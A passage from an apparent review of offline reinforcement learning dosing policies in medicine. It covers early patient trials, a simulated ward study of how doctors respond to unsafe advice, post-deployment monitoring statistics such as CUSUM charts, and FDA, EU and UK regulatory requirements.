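However, the trial had no control group, and its patients had come to hospital to get their glucose under control. In calculating their sample size, Wang and colleagues assumed that doctors' ordinary adjustments would lower mean glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from a starting level of 11. Mean glucose fell by the same amount in the trial, so the result is about what usual care would have achieved. The safety evidence is also limited, because seeing no severe episodes in 16 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%.

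### Brain stimulation and an incontinence app

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain. At the time of the trial, approved devices in the United States delivered pulses only at a constant strength, which drained the battery and could cause side effects such as impaired speech. Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, trained a policy to adjust the strength every two seconds in response to beta activity, a brain rhythm that tends to be stronger in people with the disease. The policy loses 1 point whenever beta activity is above a threshold and up to 0.3 points for the strength of the pulses.

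No clinician can approve a decision every two seconds, so safety depended on capping the policy at the strength clinicians had set for the patient's standard treatment and on having clinical experts supervise every session. Sessions lasted 5 to 20 minutes.

In early sessions, the device also chose strengths at random between a safe minimum and the standard level, which would be unacceptable with vasopressors. Random choices don't depend on the patient's condition, so these data avoid the confounding that affects hospital records. Between monthly visits, Gao and colleagues retrained each patient's policies and used off-policy evaluation to choose which ones to test next.

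Four patients received about 15 hours of RL-controlled stimulation in total, with sessions of standard stimulation in between. The RL policies used 20% to 55% less energy. They did not differ significantly from standard treatment on most of the other measures, which included hand movement, tremor and the patients' own ratings.

The team calls this "non-inferior", but a non-significant difference doesn't establish that. To show non-inferiority, researchers must decide beforehand how much worse a result they would accept, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. Switching the stimulation off produced significant differences on most measures, so those measures could detect a complete loss of treatment, but they might have missed a modest decline.

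The incontinence app carries much less risk. In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave it to 16 men for three months. The app suggests when to drink and urinate and how long to exercise the pelvic floor muscles. Preset ranges limit each change to the plan, and a clinician reviews the plan if the model's output is uncertain or the patient has complex conditions.

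The median number of leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day. This trial had no control group either, and 11 of the men had undergone surgery only one to three months earlier. Incontinence after this operation typically lasts 3 to 12 months, so many of them would probably have improved anyway. The model's reward depended on whether the men completed their training and avoided abrupt changes, and did not include leaks. Fan and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

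Their paper is inconsistent about whether the app experiments on its users. It states that the model learns without "real-time exploration in patients", but also that the app occasionally picks an option other than the one with the highest Q-value. This hardly matters when the app is suggesting a few extra minutes of exercise, but the same rule in a sepsis model would sometimes give a patient a dose that the model rated as worse.

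### A randomised trial of insulin advice

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger randomized trial of AI insulin advice, with 149 type 2 diabetes patients at three Chinese hospitals. For five days, 75 patients received doses based on the system's advice, which a doctor confirmed each morning. Senior specialists chose the doses for the other 74.

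Glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The difference of 2.7 percentage points had a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0, and the team had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 6 points. The system is therefore unlikely to keep patients in the target range for over about 40 minutes a day less than the specialists would. Neither group had a severe episode of low glucose.

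It is doubtful whether this counts as a trial of RL. Although several of the researchers also worked on RL-DITR, and both trials took place at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, Ying and colleagues describe their algorithm only as machine learning and cite a different feasibility study for it. A review of randomised trials, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, also calls the system machine learning-driven, and warns that "AI-assisted" covers diverse methods. The trial does show that hospitals can test daily dosing advice in a randomised comparison.

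Insulin is unusually well suited to such a trial because doctors agree on the blood glucose target, and a blood test shows within hours whether a dose was too high. In sepsis, doctors disagree about the doses, and the most important outcome is survival.

### Why OVISS is not a trial

The OVISS study, published in *JAMA*, tested its rule for starting vasopressin on records from 227 outside hospitals, a much broader external validation than any system that reached patients has had. But the patients' treatment was over before the analysis began, so nobody received vasopressin because of the rule. Frost and colleagues classify the study as purely retrospective, like the original AI Clinician study.

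The 19% lower odds of death among patients whose treatment agreed with the rule may reflect confounding, because doctors decided who got the drug and when. The E-value, calculated for a common outcome, is about 1.5, so an unrecorded factor with a risk ratio of 1.5 for both agreement with the rule and death could explain the whole benefit. A difference in how ill patients looked could easily be that strong.

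A randomised trial would remove this doubt, because chance would decide which patients' doctors saw the advice. If 30% of patients die under usual care and using the rule lowers the odds of death by 19%, mortality would fall to about 26%. A trial would need about 3,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, roughly 100 times as many as the three offline RL trials treated in total.

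These studies did not follow the order of Zhao's ladder. OVISS has wide external validation but no prospective test, while the brain stimulation policies went straight to testing in the patients whose data had trained them. That direct move to patients is easier to defend because a supervisor can end a 15-minute stimulation session at any moment, and Zhao argues that the evidence required should rise with how immediate and irreversible an action is. A missed or mistimed vasopressor in septic shock may be impossible to undo. The highest rung a study has reached is therefore a poor guide to the strength of its evidence unless readers also know what the model was allowed to do.

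### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

When a model only gives advice, a patient's treatment also depends on the clinician, who may accept, change, delay or ignore each recommendation. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, including several of the AI Clinician's creators, studied how doctors respond to dangerous advice.

In one study, researchers put 38 intensive care doctors through six sepsis cases each in a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each case, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour and then saw a recommendation on a screen. The doctors believed the recommendations came from a real AI system, but the researchers had written them. Four were safe and two were unsafe. One of the unsafe recommendations was a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already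 high.

The doctors then chose their doses again and said whether they would stop the AI's recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

| Response | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Would stop it or ask a senior colleague | 92% | – |

The paper's abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this figure includes those who only asked for a second opinion. A senior colleague would probably have rejected the advice, though the experiment didn't test that. Junior doctors asked for senior help in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%, but the two groups stopped unsafe advice about equally often.

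In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind after the doctor had decided whether to stop the advice, and succeeded only 5% of the time.

The team also measured how far the advice moved each doctor's dose:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

Influence is 0 if the doctor ignored the advice and 1 if the doctor followed it completely. If a doctor first chooses 0.2 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute, sees a recommendation of 0.6 and settles on 0.3, the influence is 0.25. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, which is a warning sign because the unsafe recommendations were extreme. With an influence of 0.25, a recommendation of 1.0 would move the same doctor from 0.2 to 0.4, doubling the dose even though the doctor mostly disregarded the advice.

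### Did explanations help?

Each recommendation came with four kinds of explanation that a real RL system could provide. The screen showed how much higher the recommended dose's Q-value was than the alternatives', how the dose would change the predicted risk of death, the five most important patient measurements, and the three past cases that had influenced the model most.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. These doctors looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones, so they apparently noticed that something was wrong. But they didn't pay more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, or go back to the chart or the monitor more often.

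This suggests doctors judged the dose mainly against what they already knew about the patient. It doesn't prove explanations are useless, because no group of doctors saw the advice without them. Zhao adds that an explanation can sound plausible without reflecting what determined the model's choice. In that case, a doctor who did read it might become more confident in a bad dose.

### Is a doctor's review enough?

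The simulation somewhat supports relying on doctors. They stopped most of the dangerous advice, rarely gave in to pressure from the nurse, and could use information that isn't in any database. The insulin trials are also mildly reassuring, because doctors reviewed the doses and no patient had a severe episode of low glucose.

Doctors who reject 83% of unsafe doses would still let some through when a model gives advice around the clock. Suppose 100 patients each get 18 recommendations over three days, and 2% of these are unsafe, about the same share as in the AI Clinician's hazard tests. Of the 36 unsafe recommendations, doctors would stop 30 and let 6 through. At the rates in the simulation, they would also stop about 510 of the 1,764 safe ones. Only about one rejection in 18 would involve unsafe advice, so a hospital couldn't treat rejections as a reliable sign of danger. Patients would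 also lose any benefit from the safe advice that doctors rejected.

Doctors on real wards could miss more unsafe recommendations than those in the simulation, who had no time pressure and were asked directly whether to stop each recommendation. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have made doctors look better at catching them. However, some doctors who didn't stop a recommendation may still have chosen a safer dose themselves.

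Clinicians may also become less vigilant as they use a system. Zhao warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily, and of alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to frequent warnings. In the randomised insulin trial, doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. They could have done so because nearly all the recommendations were good or because they had stopped checking them. A hospital could test whether regular users still check recommendations by giving them deliberately unsafe advice in a simulator.

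Even an attentive doctor can catch only advice that looks wrong, and would miss a series of reasonable-looking doses that leads to more deaths. RL is supposed to help when doctors don't know the best dose, which is also when they are least able to judge its advice.

A runtime filter can take over part of the checking by blocking extreme doses like those in the simulation, so doctors can concentrate on patients whom the rules don't fit. If doctors also enter their own dose before seeing the advice, as they did in the simulation, the hospital can measure how much the advice changes their dose, even when they believe they have rejected it.

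## How is a deployed model monitored, and what do regulators require?

A treatment policy that was safe at launch can become unsafe even if nobody changes it. The laboratory may replace an analyser, sicker patients may arrive, or new guidelines may change what doctors do before they see the advice. Monitoring means measuring the model's inputs, advice and results for as long as a hospital uses it. The documented failures come from clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk but don't choose a treatment, because so few patients have been treated using an offline RL model.

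### What to track

Zhao recommends tracking data quality, the distribution of recommended actions, the model's uncertainty, overrides, and outcomes overall and by subgroup. A hospital should also track how many recommendations fall outside the support of the training records.

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis a year and each gets 18 recommendations, for a total of about 350 recommendations a week. The times in the table are rough estimates for a hospital of that size.

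| Measure | Example of a problem | Time to a clear signal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The laboratory reports lactate in a different unit | Hours to days |
| Recommended doses | The top vasopressor level doubles from 5% to 10% of recommendations | One to a few weeks |
| Share outside the support | A kind of patient arrives who was rare in the training data | Weeks |
| Overrides | Doctors reject more of the advice | Weeks to months |
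| Deaths | Mortality rises from 20% to 30% | Months |
| Deaths | Mortality rises from 20% to 22% | Years |
| Deaths in a subgroup | Mortality rises from 20% to 30% in a tenth of patients | Years |

Input checks detect problems fastest because one fault usually affects every patient. For example, a lactate of 2 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL. If the laboratory switches from mmol/L to mg/dL and the software doesn't convert the values, a fairly well patient will appear to be in deep shock, but a check on the day's median lactate will show a ninefold jump.

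Changes in recommended doses take a little longer to detect. If the top vasopressor level normally makes up 5% of recommendations, the hospital expects about 17 in a week, and a doubling would produce about 35. That increase would be very unlikely by chance if recommendations were independent, but one very ill patient can receive several top-level recommendations, so the hospital should count patients too.

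A shift in doses may also be correct, because sicker patients need more treatment. To find the cause of a shift, the hospital can run the same stored test cases through the model every day. If the advice for those cases changes, the software has changed. Otherwise, the shift comes from a change in the patients or their data.

Override rates are harder to interpret. In the simulated ward, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. At those rates, if the share of recommendations that were unsafe rose from 2% to 10%, the overall rejection rate would rise only from 30% to 34%. To detect this reliably, the hospital would need about 1,800 recommendations from before the change and 1,800 from after it, or about five weeks of data from each period. A falling rate can mean that the advice has improved or that doctors are checking it less. Recording a reason for each override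 makes the numbers more useful.

### Why deaths are a slow signal

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in mortality from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital needs this many patients before the change and the same number after it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% requires 7.84 × 0.3316 / 0.0004, or about 6,500 patients per group. The hospital would take six and a half years after launch to treat that many patients, and about 130 more of them would have died than under the old rate. Detecting a rise to 30% requires only about 290 patients per group, which would take three and a half months. In a subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients, detecting the same rise would take about three years.

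Twenty such hospitals could pool their data and detect the smaller rise in about four months. Pooling works well for detecting a fault in the model itself, but it can hide a fault at a single hospital. Comparing patients before and after launch also can't separate the model's effect from other changes at the same time.

Incident reports can miss a rise in deaths caused by a model. US rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. But if 220 out of 1,000 patients die instead of 200, nobody can identify the 20 extra deaths, because each of those patients was seriously ill and each dose may have looked reasonable.

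### A control chart for deaths

A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart updates after every patient, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for a fixed number of patients before checking for a change. Suppose mortality is normally 20% and the hospital wants an early warning if it rises to 30%. The total starts at 0. Each death adds 3 points and each survivor subtracts 1, but the total never falls below 0. The chart signals an alarm when the total reaches 30.

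The points reflect how strongly each result supports a death rate of 30% rather than 20%. A death is 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate, and survival is 0.875 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are about 0.41 and −0.13, which are in a ratio of roughly 3 to −1.

When mortality is 20%, the average change per patient is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the total drifts back to 0. When it is 30%, the average change is +0.2 and the total climbs. A run of 15 deaths among 30 patients would set off the alarm, since the deaths add 45 and the 15 survivors subtract 15, a net rise of 30.

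| True mortality | Average number of patients before an alarm | Time at 1,000 patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 2,650 | 2.6 years |
| 22% | 960 | About a year |
| 30% | 118 | Six weeks |

The chart detects a large rise quickly, with one false alarm every two or three years. Lowering the threshold to 25 points would cut the average delay for the large rise to 93 patients, but false alarms would come every 1,240 patients. An alarm after a year is weak evidence of a rise to 22%, because false alarms are only about a third as frequent as alarms after such a rise.

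A harsh flu season could also trigger the alarm. Hospitals can adjust for this by basing each patient's points on the risk of death predicted from their condition on arrival. The prediction shouldn't use later measurements, because the model's advice has affected them. If the outcome is survival at 90 days, the chart also lags by three months.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a clinical prediction model that performed poorly after launch is a sepsis warning system from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The system raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

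Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

A study of 24 US hospitals, also led by Wong, found that the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21% in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Simple output monitoring, such as a daily count of alerts, would have revealed the change long before anyone could assess its effect on deaths.

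In 2022, the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the original version did about as well as chance when counting only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill came from data that already reflected the doctors' suspicions. The same leak can make a treatment policy look better than it is, so monitoring should use only the data available to the model before each decision.

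### How deployment changes the data

When a model's alerts lead to effective treatment, the model can appear less accurate. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help, and early treatment prevents this in 20 of them. Only 20 then deteriorate, so the proportion of correct alerts appears to fall from 40% to 20%. A model retrained on these records would learn that such patients are at lower risk and might stop flagging them. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid et al., 2023) simulated this with models that predict death and kidney injury, and found that retraining on post-deployment data made them less accurate.

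After a treatment model is deployed, new patient records can start to support whatever it already recommends. Suppose the choice between two doses makes no difference, and overall mortality is 20%. Doctors follow the model's advice for 90% of patients and override it for the 10% who worry them most, of whom 40% die. Mortality among the others is then about 18%. The recommended dose appears to cut mortality by more than half, so a model retrained on these records would recommend it even more strongly.

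The new records also contain less information about alternatives. If clinicians used to give the recommended dose to 30 patients in 100 and now give it to 90, the number who get something else falls from 70 to 10, and clinicians chose those 10 for reasons the database may not record. An off-policy evaluation would have a larger effective sample size, because more of the recorded treatment matches the policy, but it would be worse at comparing the policy with anything else.

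Hospitals can limit the damage by recording, for every decision, the model version, the dose the doctor first intended, the model's advice and the dose the patient received. The doctor's first choice is the closest record of what an unaided clinician would do, although after years of using a model, doctors' own choices may shift towards its advice. A stronger safeguard is to introduce the model on some wards before others, in random order, or to show the advice for only a random share of patients. If 10% of the 1,000 patients were treated without advice, the hospital would gain 100 a year for comparison, which is too few to compare death rates but enough to see how usual care is changing.

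### Does a doctor's review exempt the model in the United States?

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from oversight by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four criteria. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets them. A model that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis would probably fail at least three of these criteria.

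| To be exempt, the software must | A sepsis dosing policy |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Fails if it uses hourly vital signs, which the FDA treats as a pattern |
| Use medical information of accepted relevance | Passes for diagnoses and single laboratory results, but not for patterns |
| Support the clinician's judgement without giving a specific treatment directive | Fails if it recommends a single dose |
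| Let the clinician independently review the basis for the advice | Fails because the decision is urgent |

A doctor's review is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the exemption. Two of the FDA's examples are similar to this case. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device, but software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood test and offers several options for intravenous fluids need not be one, provided the clinician can review the basis for those options.

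A developer who shows a ranked list of doses instead of a single dose could satisfy the third criterion but not the fourth, because the FDA assumes that clinicians making urgent decisions have too little time to check the reasoning and are more likely to rely on the computer. In the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm that the agency has dropped urgency from the third criterion but still considers it under the fourth.

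The FDA also says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. This wouldn't apply to a sepsis model either, because the decision is urgent and guidelines accept more than one approach to fluids.

Software that supports slower decisions is more likely to be exempt from FDA device regulation. A system that suggests several insulin plans once a day from individual laboratory results might qualify, but not if it used readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which the FDA counts as a pattern. The developer would also have to describe the training data and validation results in plain language and explain how the logic applied to the particular patient, which a list of Q-values from a neural network would hardly do.

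### Retraining under a change control plan

Normally, a manufacturer needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has allowed the agency to authorise planned changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current version, from August 2025, has the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that this version also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new submission.

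A plan can cover both manual and automatic updates. The closest example to a dosing policy is hypothetical software that recommends ventilator settings, which its manufacturer retrains for a patient group that was too rare in the original data. The manufacturer does not need to make a new submission if the new version passes the tests in the plan, including tests against patient outcomes and adverse events. In a variant of the example, the manufacturer must make a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

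For a sepsis policy, a plan could cover retraining on newer records with the same reward, inputs and patient group. Using the model for patients outside its authorised population would need a new submission, and letting it control an infusion pump without a doctor's approval very probably would too. The FDA's examples don't mention changing the reward, but the reward defines what counts as a good result, so changing it would undermine any test that compares the old and new versions by their returns.

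Testing the new version is the hard part, because the recorded outcomes come from patients treated under the old version or by their doctors. The manufacturer would therefore have to judge the new version by off-policy evaluation or a new study. Requiring a minimum estimated value isn't enough, because retraining with just a new random seed can change the doses while the value stays much the same. A sound plan would also limit how much the doses may change between versions and require the manufacturer to repeat the hazard tests.

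In another of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer of a patient monitor compares each retrained version with the original device. If it compared each version only with the previous one, small losses could add up. For example, if each update is allowed to be 2 percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could all pass their tests and leave the device 10 points worse than the version the FDA authorised.

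The guidance also calls for the manufacturer to explain how it will monitor safety after an update, how it will find changes in subgroups, and whether it can return to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version is more complicated for a dosing policy than for an image reader. If the two versions recommend different doses for a patient already on a vasopressor, the switch could change the dose suddenly. A hospital could avoid this by having a doctor take over dosing for current patients and using the restored version only for new ones.

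### Life-cycle guidance is still a draft

The FDA has not yet settled what it expects from monitoring. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life cycle. According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, developers should validate performance across representative groups and monitor it for drift after launch. Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices* reported that the agency specifically asked for comments on its approach to monitoring.

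The draft was only a second-tier priority in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. In October 2026, the agency moved the final version to its top tier for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Until the final version is issued, US requirements for monitoring a dosing policy come from the general device rules, any conditions of the policy's authorisation, and its change control plan if it has one.

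In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a separate discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It isn't a rule, but it could affect policies built on language models, such as R-LLMC. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. That exchange suits a sepsis policy poorly, because a 2-point rise in mortality could go undetected for years, though it might suit a device whose errors show up quickly.

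Many clinical RL models come from university hospitals, which may never sell them. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres both develop and use. Under his proposal, these models would be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

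### European Union

Two sets of EU rules would apply to a dosing policy. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation, has covered new devices since May 2021. It places software that informs treatment decisions in at least class IIa, and in class III, the highest-risk class, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis dosing policy would most likely be class III. An independent organisation called a notified body would have to assess it before sale and approve significant changes, and the manufacturer would have to collect safety data for as long as it was in use.

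The AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI devices that need a notified body as high-risk and adds further duties for them. Providers must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after launch. A substantial change, including one made by retraining, requires a new assessment, but a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs, as described above for recommended doses that doctors follow.

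Both sets of rules still apply to a model when a doctor reviews its output. The device classes cover software that gives doctors information for their decisions, and the AI Act requires human oversight.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applies the high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. Manufacturers should check the consolidated text of the Act before relying on either date. The Medical Device Regulation applies in any case.

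### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, a dosing policy would need to meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025. As in the EU, classification depends on the software's intended medical purpose, so having a doctor review its output doesn't exempt it.

In 2024, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the AI Airlock, a *regulatory sandbox* in which it works with companies and the health service to find out what evidence an AI device needs. One of the first projects tested a system for monitoring AI tools across hospitals. A company that retrains a dosing policy could use the Airlock to work out which tests each new version should pass. Taking part doesn't authorise a product for sale or replace any of the usual requirements.

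### Reporting standards

Regulators see a manufacturer's full submission, but doctors and other researchers usually have only the published paper. Three checklists set out what such papers should contain:

- TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or test prediction models.
- DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies of decision support in live clinical use.
- CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials of AI interventions.

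Reporting guidelines for clinical AI cover much of what a reader of an RL study needs. CONSORT-AI, for example, covers the algorithm version, how the trial handled poor or missing input data, how the output contributed to decisions, and an analysis of errors. DECIDE-AI covers how clinicians used the system and whether they followed its advice. TRIPOD+AI covers how developers tuned the hyperparameters.

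None of the three was written for treatment policies learned from old records, and none specifically lists the reward, the discount factor, the number of random seeds or the support for the recommended treatments among the items to report. A trial report could therefore satisfy CONSORT-AI without revealing that the model's reward ignored overdoses, or that its developers had picked the best of 500 training runs.

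Zhao proposes an "evidence card" that would supply most of these items. It lists every part of the reward with its scale and timing, the hard limits on treatment, and the people who chose them. It also gives the effective sample size, the share of decisions outside reliable support, and the policies the team rejected during development. Support has to be checked in clinically important states as well as across the full set of records.

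The card also has a section on use after launch, which covers the rules for overrides, the events that trigger a new evaluation, the procedure for returning to an earlier version, and the person responsible for approval. Developers don't have to report results from every random seed on the card. With each update, they should also publish the doses the new version recommends, so that a hospital can tell whether its patients' treatment will change.
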